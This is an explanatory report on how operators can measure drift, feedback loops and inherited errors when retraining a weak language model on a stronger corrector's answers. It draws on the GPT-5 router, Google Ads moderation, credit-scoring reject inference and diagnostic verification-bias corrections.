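If the model judges its answers by its own majority vote, its judgments can become less accurate during training. In one run that Gupta and Joshi cite, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. In another study, providing correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse if the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not if they chose them at random.

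### Students that outperform their teachers

A student model doesn't necessarily repeat its teacher's mistakes. In *Prompt Candidates, then Distill*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-3.5 with small classifiers trained on its labels. On all six text-classification tasks, the small classifier was more accurate on new texts than GPT-3.5 with worked examples in its prompt, by 0.1 to 3.8 percentage points. The largest gain was on TREC, which involves sorting questions by the kind of answer they need. The classifier scored 81.0% and GPT-3.5 scored 77.2%.

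The small classifiers were also more accurate than GPT-3.5 on their own training texts. On TREC, GPT-3.5 labelled 71.1% of these texts correctly, while the classifier trained on its labels reached 76.0%. The classifier must therefore have correctly classified some texts that GPT-3.5 had mislabelled.

This can happen when the wrong labels are scattered among a larger number of right ones, as in the theorem of Feng and colleagues. Suppose the corrector answers 100 similar questions about sale goods, writing "14 days" 95 times and "30 days" five times. A weak model that learns these proportions and always gives its most likely answer will say "14 days" every time. If it samples its answers, it will say "30 days" about 5% of the time. The Qwen3 students of Li and colleagues behaved similarly, returning complete lists under greedy decoding and dropping the last item when sampling.

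If the corrector nearly always outputs the wrong answer "30 days", a model that copies it perfectly is wrong under either method. Xia and colleagues' results suggest that such consistent mistakes are common. On every task, the same kind of small classifier did better when trained on human labels than on GPT-3.5's, by 1 to 21 percentage points, and it reached 97.8% on TREC with human labels. GPT-3.5's labels therefore contained many mistakes that the classifier could not average away.

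Xia and colleagues reduced this loss by asking GPT-3.5 for every label that might apply instead of just one. During training, the small classifier then used patterns across the whole dataset to choose among the candidates. Accuracy on TREC rose from 81.0% to 87.8%. A support desk could try the same when its corrector is unsure about a query, provided the possible answers form a fixed list.

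## Observations from systems in use

The retraining experiments used questions with known answers, but an operator with live traffic has to keep paying for independent labels to see a trend in its errors. OpenAI's account of its GPT-5 router and Google's paper on reviewing advertisements both describe systems that learn from their own traffic, but neither gives an independent error rate over time. The closest substitute comes from consumer lending, where one company approved nearly 2,000 loans at random.

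### The GPT-5 router

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 as a fast model for most questions, a slower model that reasons at length, and a router that picks one of them for each query. According to OpenAI's system card, the router chooses based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trains it continuously on three signals: when users switch models, how often they prefer a response, and measured correctness. The system card doesn't explain how OpenAI measures correctness, how much weight each signal gets, or how often OpenAI deploys a new version of the router, and it gives no error rate for the router's choices.

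The router chooses a model before either one has written an answer. This avoids generating and checking a first attempt, but the router can't use signs of error in the answer itself. If it sends a hard query to the fast model, the wrong answer goes to the user unchecked.

A user who notices a bad answer and switches models does part of a verifier's job. But users miss errors too, and they miss some kinds far more often than others. Suppose the support desk uses a router, and its small model gives 100 wrong answers about parcels and 100 about return periods. Customers can see that a parcel hasn't arrived, so 70 of them switch to the large model, but only 5 notice a wrong return period and switch. A router trained on these 75 switches, 93% of which concern parcels, would learn to send parcel questions to the large model but would hardly change how it handles questions about returns.

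People also switch models for reasons unrelated to errors. According to the *ChatGPT release notes*, OpenAI put the older GPT-4o back in the default menu for paying users five days after GPT-5's launch. Three days later it made GPT-5's personality warmer because users had found it too reserved. A switch from GPT-5 to GPT-4o could therefore mean that the answer was wrong or its tone was cold.

The router's choices limit what it can learn from these signals. If it sends a query to the fast model and the user doesn't switch, the reasoning model never answers that query, so there is nothing to compare. OpenAI's correctness measurements may fill some of this gap, but only if they cover queries where users didn't switch.

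### What became of the router

Fortune (2025) reported that developers complained of degraded performance after GPT-5's launch and that many people blamed the router. OpenAI soon let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", so anyone who distrusted the router could bypass it. From then on, "Auto" traffic came from people who had left it on, who may not have been typical users.

OpenAI later withdrew automatic switching from one group of customers after another. Users of the free and Go plans lost it in December 2025, a change that Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributed to cost. In March 2026, automatic switching became an option in a settings menu, according to a notice reproduced in Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI ended automatic switching from its fast "Instant" mode to "Thinking"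 for the Plus and Pro plans. Asking ChatGPT to "think harder" no longer changes the thinking level on those plans, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

ChatGPT still makes some choices automatically. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* describes a setting that adds reasoning even when "Instant" is selected. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*, Enterprise and Edu workspaces no longer switch automatically unless they are set up for specialised medical routing. ChatGPT can still switch for safety reasons.

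These changes don't show whether continued training made the router better or worse. OpenAI had planned from the start to merge the models into one, so the withdrawal doesn't necessarily mean that the router had failed. The error figures OpenAI has published for later models don't measure how often a router sent real queries to a model that got them wrong. For example, in an internal OpenAI test on chosen financial, medical and legal prompts, responses with factual errors were about 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant.

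ChatGPT's safety routing provides one example of an operator changing a deferral rule after updating the faster model. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced a test in which the system could move single messages on sensitive topics to a different model (quoted in Willison, 2025). Messages that showed signs of acute distress went to reasoning models. In October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, reported that it now handled such messages as well as the reasoning model did, and began sending them there instead. OpenAI gave no figures in the announcement, so outsiders could not check this claim.

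### One verdict for many advertisements

Google's advertising system applies each expensive verdict to many similar items. Qiao, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*, describe how it checks image advertisements against a policy on sexual content:

1. The system selects suspicious images. These resemble known violations, come from accounts with earlier violations, or get a high score from a smaller model.
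2. It removes duplicates and images that already have a label, then picks a varied sample of the rest.
3. A large language model that can read images decides whether each sampled image breaks the policy.
4. The system copies each label to nearly identical images, including ones that arrive later.
5. All the labelled images, including those with copied labels, help to select candidates for the next round.

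The language model reviewed about 400,000 of the 400 million images collected over 30 days. Copying the labels doubled the number of advertisements marked as violations. The system labelled roughly twice as many images as an existing model that did not use a language model, and a larger share of its labels were correct. It also helped remove more than 15% of the views of violating image advertisements, though Qiao and colleagues don't explain how they estimated the total.

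These results show a gain in coverage at one point in time. They don't include an error rate for successive rounds, so they can't show whether the system stayed accurate as its own labels accumulated.

Verdicts are copied to similar images, so the effect of a wrong one depends on how many similar images there are. Suppose the language model reviews 100 images and gets one wrong. If that verdict is copied to 1,000 images and each of the others to 10, then 1% of the verdicts are wrong but about half of the images have the wrong label. The error can also last, because step 2 removes labelled images from the review queue. Inter-Cascade's store of strategies can spread an error similarly.

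Steps 1 and 5 form a feedback loop, because each confirmed violation helps the system find more images like it to review. A new kind of violation may never reach the language model if it resembles nothing in the store, comes from an account with a clean record and gets a low score from the smaller model. The first stage of TikTok's video cascade has a similar gap.

A second Google system looks for the opposite error, advertisers that classifiers wrongly flagged. *Advertiser Content Understanding via LLMs for Google Ads Safety* (2024) describes how Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a large language model, reviews only advertisers whose advertisements the cheaper classifiers may have flagged too often, because reviewing every advertiser would cost too much. This selection can help clear wrongly flagged advertisers, but it isn't designed to find violations that the classifiers missed. Reviews from the two systems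 therefore could not be combined into an overall error rate without a further sample of ordinary advertisements.

### Lenders that learn only from accepted applicants

Lenders have faced a similar problem for decades. A scoring model predicts which applicants will repay, but the lender learns the outcome only for those it accepts. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Katsas and Lessmann, 2019) explains that if the lender trains its next model only on these borrowers, that model performs worse on the full range of applicants.

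To measure the problem, a lender has to accept some people it would normally turn away. Monedo, which made small consumer loans in Spain, did this by accepting 1,967 applicants without scoring them. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) compares them with applicants from the company's ordinary business between 2013 and 2019. It counts a loan as bad if the borrower fell behind on payments for at least three months in a row.

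| | Accepted after scoring | Rejected after scoring | Accepted at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 39,579 | 18,047 | 1,967 |
| Bad loans | 39% | unknown | 66% |

The company historically accepted only 20% to 40% of applicants, so the data evidently leave out many of those it rejected.

A useful scoring model should lower the rate of bad loans among accepted applicants. But testing a new model only on this unusually safe group can give misleading results. Kozodoi and colleagues trained models on some of the accepted borrowers, estimated their performance on others, and checked the estimates against the random sample. One measure was the rate of bad loans if the lender accepted the 20% to 40% of applicants that the model ranked safest. The true rate for a model trained only on accepted borrowers was about 24%, and the estimates were typically off by 3.6 percentage points. A statistical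 correction for the missing outcomes reduced the typical error to 1.3 points.

Correcting the training data helped less. The best method added guessed outcomes for a carefully chosen minority of the rejected applicants, and lowered the rate of bad loans from 23.9% to 22.1%. Treating every rejected applicant as a bad borrower raised it to 31.4%. That method assumes the old model's rejections were correct, much as self-training assumes a verifier's acceptances were correct. Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that better training could add up to 2.1 cents of profit per dollar lent, and that a more accurate estimate of performance could add up to 5.7 cents by helping the lender decide how many applicants to accept.

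The Monedo data don't cover successive rounds of retraining, so Kozodoi and colleagues simulated them. In each of 500 rounds, a simulated lender accepted applicants with a low predicted risk, learned whether they repaid, and retrained its model on everyone it had accepted so far. The mix of applicants stayed the same throughout. The model improved as the data accumulated, but its rate of bad loans averaged 6 percentage points higher than that of a model trained on the outcomes of all applicants. When the lender tested its model only on accepted applicants, it expected about 1.4% bad loans, but the true figure was about 21%.

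In the lending simulation, a model that selected its own training data improved but remained worse than it could have been. Rajput and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulated cascade. The shortfall in the lending simulation was larger when the lender accepted a smaller share of applicants. If the same is true of cascades, a falling deferral rate could make the problem worse, because the stronger model then labels a smaller share of the queries.

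### Where the comparison with lending fails

A lender's labels are much more trustworthy than a cascade's. They record whether borrowers repaid, which the scoring model doesn't decide. In a cascade, the weak model trains on answers written by a corrector, and some of those answers are wrong. Lending data therefore offer no evidence about errors that a weak model inherits from its corrector.

A cascade collects the stronger model's answers to the queries that the weak model seemed likely to get wrong, so its labelled group looks harder than queries overall. This is the opposite of the lender's bias, because the lender sees outcomes for the applicants its model favoured, who look safer than applicants overall.

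The mistakes that stay hidden in a cascade differ from those in lending. If a lender accepts a bad borrower, missed payments reveal the mistake within months, and the next model can learn from it. But the lender doesn't find out about the good applicants it turned away, and it loses their business. In a cascade, the hidden mistakes are the wrong answers that the system accepted and sent to customers. No later event is certain to expose them, since a customer who was told the wrong return period may never try to return anything.

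A random sample is also far cheaper for a cascade than for a lender. Monedo accepted 1,967 people at random, and about 1,300 of them failed to repay on time. The support desk could check 2,000 randomly chosen answers for only the cost of staff time, without changing what any customer receives.

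## How to measure drift, feedback loops and inherited errors

A cascade's own records cannot tell the operator whether retraining has improved the weak model, because every error that the verifier accepts counts as a correct answer. Suppose the support desk's verifier rejects 250 of 1,000 answers before retraining and 210 afterwards. Two quite different changes could explain the fall:

| | Before | If the weak model improved | If its errors became more plausible |
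|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and rejected | 180 | 140 | 140 |
| Right and rejected | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Wrong and accepted | 120 | 120 | 160 |
| Right and accepted | 630 | 670 | 630 |
| Rejections that the operator sees | 250 | 210 | 210 |

If the corrector gets 5% of its queries wrong, delivered error is about 13% in the first case and 17% in the second. Because the deferral rate and the apparent error are the same in both, the shop needs labels from a source other than the verifier to tell them apart.

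### A random audit sample

The basic tool is an audit sample, a random selection of queries whose answers an independent person labels. Every query must have the same chance of selection, whatever the verifier decided about it. Auditors label the weak model's answer and, if the corrector replaced it, the replacement. The first label is needed to measure the weak model's error and the miss rate, and the second to measure delivered error.

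Suppose the shop wants to estimate the share of all queries on which the verifier accepts a wrong answer. It expects about 12% and wants a 95% margin of error of 3 percentage points. For an expected share *p* and a margin *m*, the number of labels is:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*² = 3.84 × 0.12 × 0.88 / 0.03² ≈ 451

Detecting a change takes more labels, because both periods have sampling error. To detect a rise from *p*₁ to *p*₂, each period needs:

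*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a rise from 12% to 16%, this is 7.84 × (0.1056 + 0.1344) / 0.0016, or about 1,180 labels per period. The number depends heavily on the size of the rise:

| Rise in error | Labels per period |
|---|---|
| 12% to 20% | about 330 |
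| 12% to 16% | about 1,180 |
| 12% to 14% | about 4,430 |

A team that audits 40 answers a day collects about 1,200 in a month. It should compare each month's error rate with that of a fixed starting period as well as with the month before. If the error rate rises by one percentage point a month, month-to-month comparisons with samples this size will probably miss it.

These sizes apply to the overall rate. If gift-card questions make up 5% of traffic, an audit of 451 queries contains about 23 of them. The miss rate is also less precise than the overall rate, because it depends only on queries that the weak model got wrong. An audit of 451 would include about 135 of those, so a miss rate of 40% would have a margin of error of about 8 points.

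The shop needs fewer labels if it samples accepted and rejected answers separately. It already knows that the verifier accepted 75% of answers, so it only needs to estimate the share of those that are wrong. About 323 labels on accepted answers would give the same 3-point margin as 451 on all queries. The shop would still need some labels on the corrector's replacements to calculate delivered error.

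Audited queries should stay out of the training set if the shop wants to use them again.

### Correcting for selective checking

Many operators already have some checked answers, but not a random selection of them. Staff may review low-confidence answers more often than confident ones, for example. If each query's chance of a check is known and above zero, the operator can correct for this by weighting. An answer with a 2% chance of a check stands for 50 answers, and one with a 50% chance stands for two. This is inverse-probability weighting:

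estimated error = (1/*N*) × Σ (*y* / *π*)

*N* is the total number of queries, *y* is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and *π* is the chance that the query received a label. The sum runs over the labelled queries.

Suppose the support desk runs a confidence-gated cascade that handles 30,000 queries a month. It sends a random 2% of the queries on which the weak model had high confidence to the large model as well, and people label the weak model's answers to all of these. They also label a random 6% of the queries on which the weak model had low confidence.

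| | Queries | Chance of a label | Labelled | Wrong | Estimated total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 22,500 | 2% | 450 | 72 | 3,600 |
| Unsure | 7,500 | 6% | 450 | 324 | 5,400 |

Of the 900 labelled answers, 396 are wrong, or 44%. The weighted estimate is 9,000 wrong answers out of 30,000, or 30%. The confident group's 3,600 errors are 12% of all queries, and these are the ones that reach customers uncorrected.

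People have to do the labelling here, because using the large model's answers as labels would hide every error that the two models share.

The estimate becomes unstable if the chance of labeling an answer is very small, as it eventually is in Nie and colleagues' system. At a rate of 0.1%, the shop would label about 22 confident answers a month, each representing 1,000 queries, so finding one more error would raise the estimated error rate by 3.3 points. At 2%, one more error would raise it by less than 0.2 points. An operator who wants to keep measuring should therefore set a minimum for the random labeling rate.

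### The Begg-Greenes correction

Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate a screening test. Patients with an abnormal result usually get a biopsy, and most patients with a normal result do not, so researchers rarely learn which normal results were wrong. Begg and Greenes proposed a correction that assumes the biopsied patients in each group are typical of that group. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* describes this correction as a form of inverse weighting.

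Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients. Of 100 with abnormal scans, 75 had a biopsy, which found disease in 50. Of 400 with normal scans, only 40 had a biopsy, which found disease in 5. Among the patients with a biopsy, the scan had detected 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. But if patients without a biopsy had disease at the same rate as those with the same scan result who had one, then about 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans and 50 of the 400 with normal scans had disease. In that case, the scan detected about 67 of 117 cases, or 57%.

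In a verify-all cascade, a rejection corresponds to an abnormal scan and an accepted error to a missed case. The corrected miss rate is:

*β* = *A* / (*A* + *R*)

*A* is the number of accepted answers multiplied by the share of checked accepted answers that were wrong. *R* is the same product for rejected answers. Suppose auditors check 100 of a day's 250 rejected answers and find 72 wrong, then check 50 of the 750 accepted answers and find 8 wrong. The raw counts give a miss rate of 8 in 80, or 10%. After correcting for the different shares checked, *A* is 120 and *R* is 180, so the miss rate is 120 in 300, or 40%.

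The correction relies on an assumption that *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) sets out for screening tests: whether a patient gets a biopsy may depend on the test results, but not on whether the patient actually has the disease. The paper repeats earlier advice to biopsy a random share of patients who test negative. In its own prostate screening study, only one of the 221 men who tested negative on all three tests had a biopsy, and he was selected because a computer system had spotted a lesion on his scan, not at random.

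The equivalent mistake in a cascade is to check accepted answers only when a customer complains. Customers complain more often about wrong answers, so the checked answers would contain a higher proportion of errors than accepted answers overall. Customers also complain only about errors they notice, so the checks could miss an entire type of error. Checking a random sample of accepted answers avoids both problems.

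Even with random checks, the estimate depends on a small number of wrong answers that the verifier accepted. In the example above, 8 wrong answers out of 50 are consistent with a true rate of about 8% to 29%, so the miss rate could be anywhere from 26% to 54%. Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in simulated screening studies with 5,000 participants. When only 10% had a biopsy, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true accuracy 77% of the time.

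Finding no errors can be especially misleading. Cronin and Vickers describe a cervical-cancer study that reported 100% sensitivity after correction, meaning that the test missed no cases. The researchers had found no missed cases among the women they checked, but finding just one would have lowered the figure to 70%. If the shop's auditors find no errors in 50 accepted answers, the true error rate could still be nearly 6%, or more than 40 wrong answers a day.

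### Using the verdicts to add precision

The verifier judges every answer, but people can label only a few. Even an unreliable verifier can make an estimate more precise if the operator uses independent labels to measure how often the verifier is wrong.

One way is to work backwards from the rejection rate. With the miss rate *β* and false-rejection rate *f* from an audit, the Rogan-Gladen estimator gives the weak model's error as:

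*q* = (rejection rate − *f*) / (1 − *β* − *f*)

For the support desk, this gives (0.25 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.40 − 0.10) = 0.30, which is correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this kind of correction because raw verdicts give a biased estimate.

But retraining can change *β*. If *β* rises to 0.60 while *q* stays at 0.30, the verifier rejects only 19% of answers. With the old *β*, the formula gives an error rate of 18%, and the shop would wrongly conclude that retraining had lowered the error rate by 12 percentage points.

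*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this mistake can reverse a comparison between two models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The two judge models distinguished correct from incorrect answers much better for Qwen than for Gemma. When Fiedler used the same judge error rates for both models, the estimates put Gemma 33 points behind with one judge and 22 points behind with the other, and neither interval included zero. A retrained weak model may differ less from its previous version than Gemma does from Qwen, but the shop should still estimate the verifier's error rates separately for each version, with confidence intervals, before comparing the versions.

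The denominator in the formula, 1 − *β* − *f*, measures how well the verifier separates right answers from wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. Dividing by a small number magnifies any error in the numerator, so the Rogan-Gladen estimator works badly with a poor verifier.

Prediction-powered inference is more robust. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the average prediction over a large unlabelled set and subtract the average prediction error on a small labelled one. For the weak model's error, the prediction is the verifier's rejection:

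estimate = (rejection rate on unlabelled queries) − (average of *v* − *y* on labelled queries)

Here *v* is 1 if the verifier rejected the answer, and *y* is 1 if the answer was wrong. Suppose the shop labels 500 random queries and has only verdicts for another 30,000, of which the verifier rejected 25%. In the labelled sample, the verifier accepted 60 wrong answers and rejected 35 correct ones. The average of *v* − *y* is (35 − 60)/500 = −0.05, so the estimated error rate is 0.25 − (−0.05) = 0.30, or 30%.

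The 95% margin is:

1.96 × √(variance of (*v* − *y*)/500 + variance of *v*/30,000)

Both variances are 0.1875 in this example, which gives a margin of 3.8 points. The 500 labels alone would have given 4.0, so the verdicts narrowed the margin very little.

A variant called PPI++ gives the verdicts less weight when they are unreliable:

estimate = (error rate in the labelled sample) + *λ* × (rejection rate on unlabelled queries − rejection rate in the labelled sample)

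The best *λ* here is about 0.55, and the margin falls to 3.4 points. Without the verdicts, the shop would need about 690 labels to get the same margin.

These methods do not require an accurate verifier, but the labelled and unlabelled queries must come from the same distribution, and the verifier must not have trained on the labelled ones. The weak model must not have trained on them either, because its answers to queries it has trained on are not typical.

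Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, tested these estimators on human preferences between chatbot answers. They used labels for a random 10% of 414 to 494 comparisons, repeating this over 1,000 random splits. For some pairs of chatbots, the 90% intervals computed from raw verdicts never contained the true value. PPI++ intervals contained it about as often as they should and were 27 to 30 points wide. The Rogan-Gladen intervals always contained it but were nearly useless at 76 to 96 points wide. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that limiting the judge's error rates to a plausible range brings further gains when labels are scarce, but introduces a small bias.

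None of this makes errors among accepted answers much easier to measure. Every accepted answer has the same verdict, so the verdict can't help identify which ones are wrong. The shop would need a second signal that varies among accepted answers, such as the verifier's probability or an unrelated model's verdict. It could then apply prediction-powered inference to the accepted answers alone.

### Separating the causes of drift

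Suppose audits show that delivered error has risen from 12% to 16%. The queries may have become harder, the weak model may have got worse, or the verifier or corrector may have changed. To find out which, the operator has to hold some of these constant while the others vary. That takes three preparations before the first round of retraining:

- Pin the verifier and corrector to fixed versions. Rajput and colleagues also stored each verdict, so that an identical answer always received the same one.
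- Keep a frozen copy of the original weak model. It need only answer the audited queries, and its answers do not go to customers.
- Set aside a fixed probe set of labelled queries from the starting period.

In every later period, the operator draws a fresh random sample of queries. The frozen and current weak models then both answer the old and the new queries, with the same verifier and corrector. The delivered errors might be:

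| | Frozen weak model | Current weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Probe set of old queries | 12% | 10% |
| Fresh sample of current queries | 15% | 16% |

The frozen model's error rose by 3 points between the old and new queries, which only a change in the queries can explain. The retrained model does 1 point worse than the frozen one on current queries, which accounts for the rest of the 4-point rise. But retraining lowered error on the old queries by 2 points, so the shop might suspect that the weak model has specialised in questions that customers now ask less often.

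The split depends on the order of comparison. If the shop first compares the models on old queries and then changes the queries, retraining accounts for −2 points and the queries for +6. Both calculations are correct, because the effect of retraining depends on the queries. Reporting all four rates is better than attributing a single percentage to each cause.

The shop may be unable to pin a verifier if its provider withdraws old versions. It can instead keep a set of labelled answers and submit them to the verifier every period. If the verdicts change by more than their usual random variation, the verifier has changed. The shop can also find the new version's miss rate without new labels by running it on previously audited answers, whose labels still apply.

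It also helps to split delivered error into errors the verifier accepted and errors the corrector made, which Rajput and colleagues recorded separately in every round. A rise in the corrector's errors could come from a new version of the corrector or from harder queries, but not from a verifier that accepts more errors.

Comparing two models on the same queries takes fewer queries than comparing them on separate samples. Suppose only the frozen model is right on 7% of queries, only the current model is right on 3%, and both are right or both are wrong on the rest. A shared sample of about 490 queries has an 80% chance of detecting this 4-point difference. Separate samples would need about 1,180 queries per model for the same chance. If both models give the same answer, one label covers both.

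The probe set can go out of date. If the shop changes its return period, the old labels become wrong, and a model that has learned the new policy will appear to have got worse. The shop should review the labels whenever its policies change and keep the probe queries out of training.

### Drift detectors without labels

Automatic drift detectors compare recent queries or confidence scores with earlier ones. They need no labels, so they can react quickly. If questions about returns rise from 20% to 25% of 1,000 daily queries, a simple test has a good chance of detecting the change from one day of data at each level. An audit collecting 40 labels a day would need a month to detect a 4-point rise in error.

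A detector cannot show whether the answers have become less accurate. If the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, the questions, answers and confidence scores stay the same, so a detector finds nothing unusual even though the answers are now wrong. If retraining raises every confidence score by 0.05 without changing any answers, the detector reports a change even though the weak model is as accurate as before.

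A calibrated model's average confidence is an estimate of its accuracy, but retraining can disturb calibration, and checking for this requires labels. A detector is therefore most useful for deciding when to run an extra audit and which topics to sample more heavily.

### Testing for a feedback loop

An audit can show that a retrained cascade has got worse, but not whether the cause was the weak model's influence on its own training data. The wrong learning rate could have done the same damage. Testing for a feedback loop takes an experiment in which copies of one weak model receive different training data over several rounds:

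- The deferred arm trains on the corrector's answers to queries that its own current version defers.
- The random arm trains on the corrector's answers to randomly chosen queries.
- The fixed-selection arm trains on the corrector's answers to queries that the original weak model would have deferred.
- The untrained arm stays as it is.

The first three arms should use the same corrector, training recipe and number of examples in each round. The deferred arm will defer fewer queries as it improves, so the other two should train on a random subset of their examples to match its number.

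The fixed-selection arm separates the effect of the feedback loop from the effect of training on difficult queries. In the first round, it and the deferred arm select training data by the same rule. From the second round on, only the deferred arm's selection changes in response to its training. If the deferred arm then has a higher error than the fixed-selection arm, the loop has done harm. If both do worse than the random arm, training on difficult queries is also a problem. If all three trained arms do worse than the untrained one, the likely cause is the training recipe or the corrector's answers.

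The simulation by Rajput and colleagues comes close to this design, but it had no arm trained on random queries alone or on a fixed selection, so it can't separate the effect of selection from the effect of the feedback loop.

All arms should answer the same test queries, and the experimenters should record the deferral rate along with delivered error, because an overconfident arm defers less and lets more errors through. They can also compare the weak models fairly by setting each arm's threshold so that all arms defer the same share of queries. They should separately report the error rate on queries that an arm has not deferred for several rounds, because errors from a feedback loop would go unnoticed there.

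Each arm needs several runs, since two runs with the same kind of data can end differently by chance. If delivered error typically varies by 2 points between runs and the experimenters want to detect a difference of 3 points, the number of runs per arm is about:

2 × 7.84 × 2² / 3² ≈ 7

Testing more queries in each run makes the result for that trained model more precise, but it doesn't show how the next training run would turn out, so additional runs are still needed.

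Labelling can quickly become the main expense. Three trained arms, each with seven runs of five rounds and 1,000 test queries per round, produce 105,000 answers to grade, and the untrained arm adds 1,000. Grading is easy if a program can check the answers. If people have to do it, the experimenters could label only the final round and reuse a label wherever two models give the same answer to a query.

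In a test on live traffic, a wrong answer can lead the customer to ask a follow-up question, so one arm's mistakes change the queries that arrive later. Assigning each customer to one arm, instead of assigning each query separately, keeps those follow-up questions in the arm that caused them.

### Testing for inherited errors

If the weak model and the corrector share more wrong answers after training, the weak model may have inherited some of them. But the overlap can also grow because more accurate models tend to make the same mistakes, even when they come from different developers, so a weak model that improves may become more similar to every strong model. The change in the weak model's overlap with an unrelated model about as accurate as the corrector provides a baseline.

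Suppose the corrector and the unrelated model each get 200 of 4,000 test questions wrong. The shop counts how often the weak model gives the same wrong answer as each of them:

| Same wrong answer as | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrector | 80 | 128 | +48 |
| Unrelated model | 72 | 84 | +12 |

The overlap with the corrector grew by 36 more questions than the overlap with the unrelated model. If general improvement affects both overlaps equally, the weak model inherited about 36 errors from the corrector, or 0.9% of the test questions. That assumption may fail if, for example, the corrector and weak model belong to the same family and would have become more alike under any training.

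The test needs many questions because strong models make few errors. Suppose the net changes in the table came from 64 questions on which the match with the corrector appeared or disappeared, and 36 on which the match with the unrelated model did. The difference of 36 between the two net changes has a standard error of about 10, so chance is unlikely to explain it. With only 1,000 questions and the same proportions, the difference would be 9 with a standard error of about 5, which could well be chance.

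If the verifier and corrector are different models, the shop can run the same test on the verifier. The shop should count matching answers on a fixed set of questions, not the share of the weak model's errors that the verifier also makes. Corrective retraining can push that share towards 100% just by removing the errors that the verifier rejects.

A more direct control is to train a second copy of the weak model on correct answers to the same queries. If only the copy trained on the corrector's answers starts to output "30 days", those answers are the likely cause. The shop has to pay for correct labels on the training queries, but it could limit the test to a few topics.

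Planted errors avoid most of the labelling, because the experimenters know in advance which mistake to look for. A shop could test its own training recipe in this way:

1. Invent a fact that the weak model could not already know, such as a return period for a made-up product.
2. Create several training sets that differ only in how often the corrector's answers about that product are wrong, for example 0%, 1%, 5% and 20% of the time.
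3. Train a copy of the weak model on each set, with several random seeds.
4. Ask each copy about the product in new wording, both with greedy decoding and with the sampling settings that customers get.
5. Submit the planted error to the verifier to see whether the cascade would catch it.

Training a copy on the set without errors shows how often it makes the mistake anyway. Testing several error rates matters because a result at one rate may not hold at others. Li and colleagues varied the teacher's error rate from 2% to 78% of answers.

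Sampled answers matter because greedy decoding can hide an occasional error. If a copy of the weak model makes the planted error 5% of the time, 200 sampled answers will contain about ten examples of it.

An operator who can read the weak model's token probabilities can use a more sensitive test. Li and colleagues measured the log-odds of the error at the point where the student chooses between right and wrong. A rise from −13 to −9 raises the probability from about 2 in a million to 1 in 8,000. A few hundred sampled answers would almost certainly miss the error at either level, but the log-odds show that training is moving the student towards it. In one pair of models, forward-KL training raised the log-odds by 10.6 within 14 steps, while reverse-KL training moved them by at most 0.4.

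Planting an error shows whether a training recipe can pass on that kind of mistake. It does not measure how many natural errors the weak model has already inherited, and a subtle misunderstanding may spread differently from a wrong number, so the two tests are worth running together. The test copies should never answer customers, and the false examples must stay out of the real training set.

### Tasks without answer keys

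All these methods require someone who can tell whether an answer is right. An auditor can check a stated return period against the policy, but advice on a complicated complaint may have no single correct answer, and two experienced employees may disagree about it.

Auditors can often still check part of an answer. The shop could ask them whether the reply states the right deadline, promises anything the policy does not allow, or leaves out a step the customer must take. They can mark the remaining disagreements as disputed. If 12% of answers are clearly wrong and another 5% are disputed, the shop can report an error rate between 12% and 17%.

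A stronger model or group of models could supply the missing labels, but it may share errors with the cascade's verifier, and then the audit would not be independent. Rajput and colleagues suggest testing an expensive group of models on mathematics problems with known answers, then trusting its labels on tasks without known answers. They did not try this, and success in mathematics may not carry over to customer complaints.

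*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) acknowledges a problem of this kind in its own tests of code quality. Human experts scored only 15 of the 54 sets of code, and a model calibrated against those scores labelled the other 39. The reported agreement is therefore mostly agreement with another model. If the shop uses model-generated labels at all, it should treat them as predictions and correct them with a random sample of human labels, as prediction-powered inference does.

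### Mistakes by human auditors

Human auditors also make mistakes. Suppose they overlook 10% of wrong answers and mark 5% of correct ones as wrong. A true error of 12% then appears as:

0.12 × 0.90 + 0.88 × 0.05 = 15.2%

A true error rate of 16% appears as 18.6%. The audit overstates both levels but still shows a rise, of 3.4 points instead of 4. Detecting this smaller rise takes about 1,900 labels per period instead of 1,180. If the shop knows the auditors' error rates, it can correct the level with the same formula it would use for a verifier: (0.152 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 12%.

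A change in the auditors' standards does more damage because it looks like drift. If new staff mark 10% of correct answers as wrong, the measured error rises from 15.2% to 19.6% even though the true error stays at 12%. To detect this, the shop can mix some previously labelled answers into every batch without telling the auditors. If the auditors now judge those answers differently, some of the apparent drift comes from the audit.

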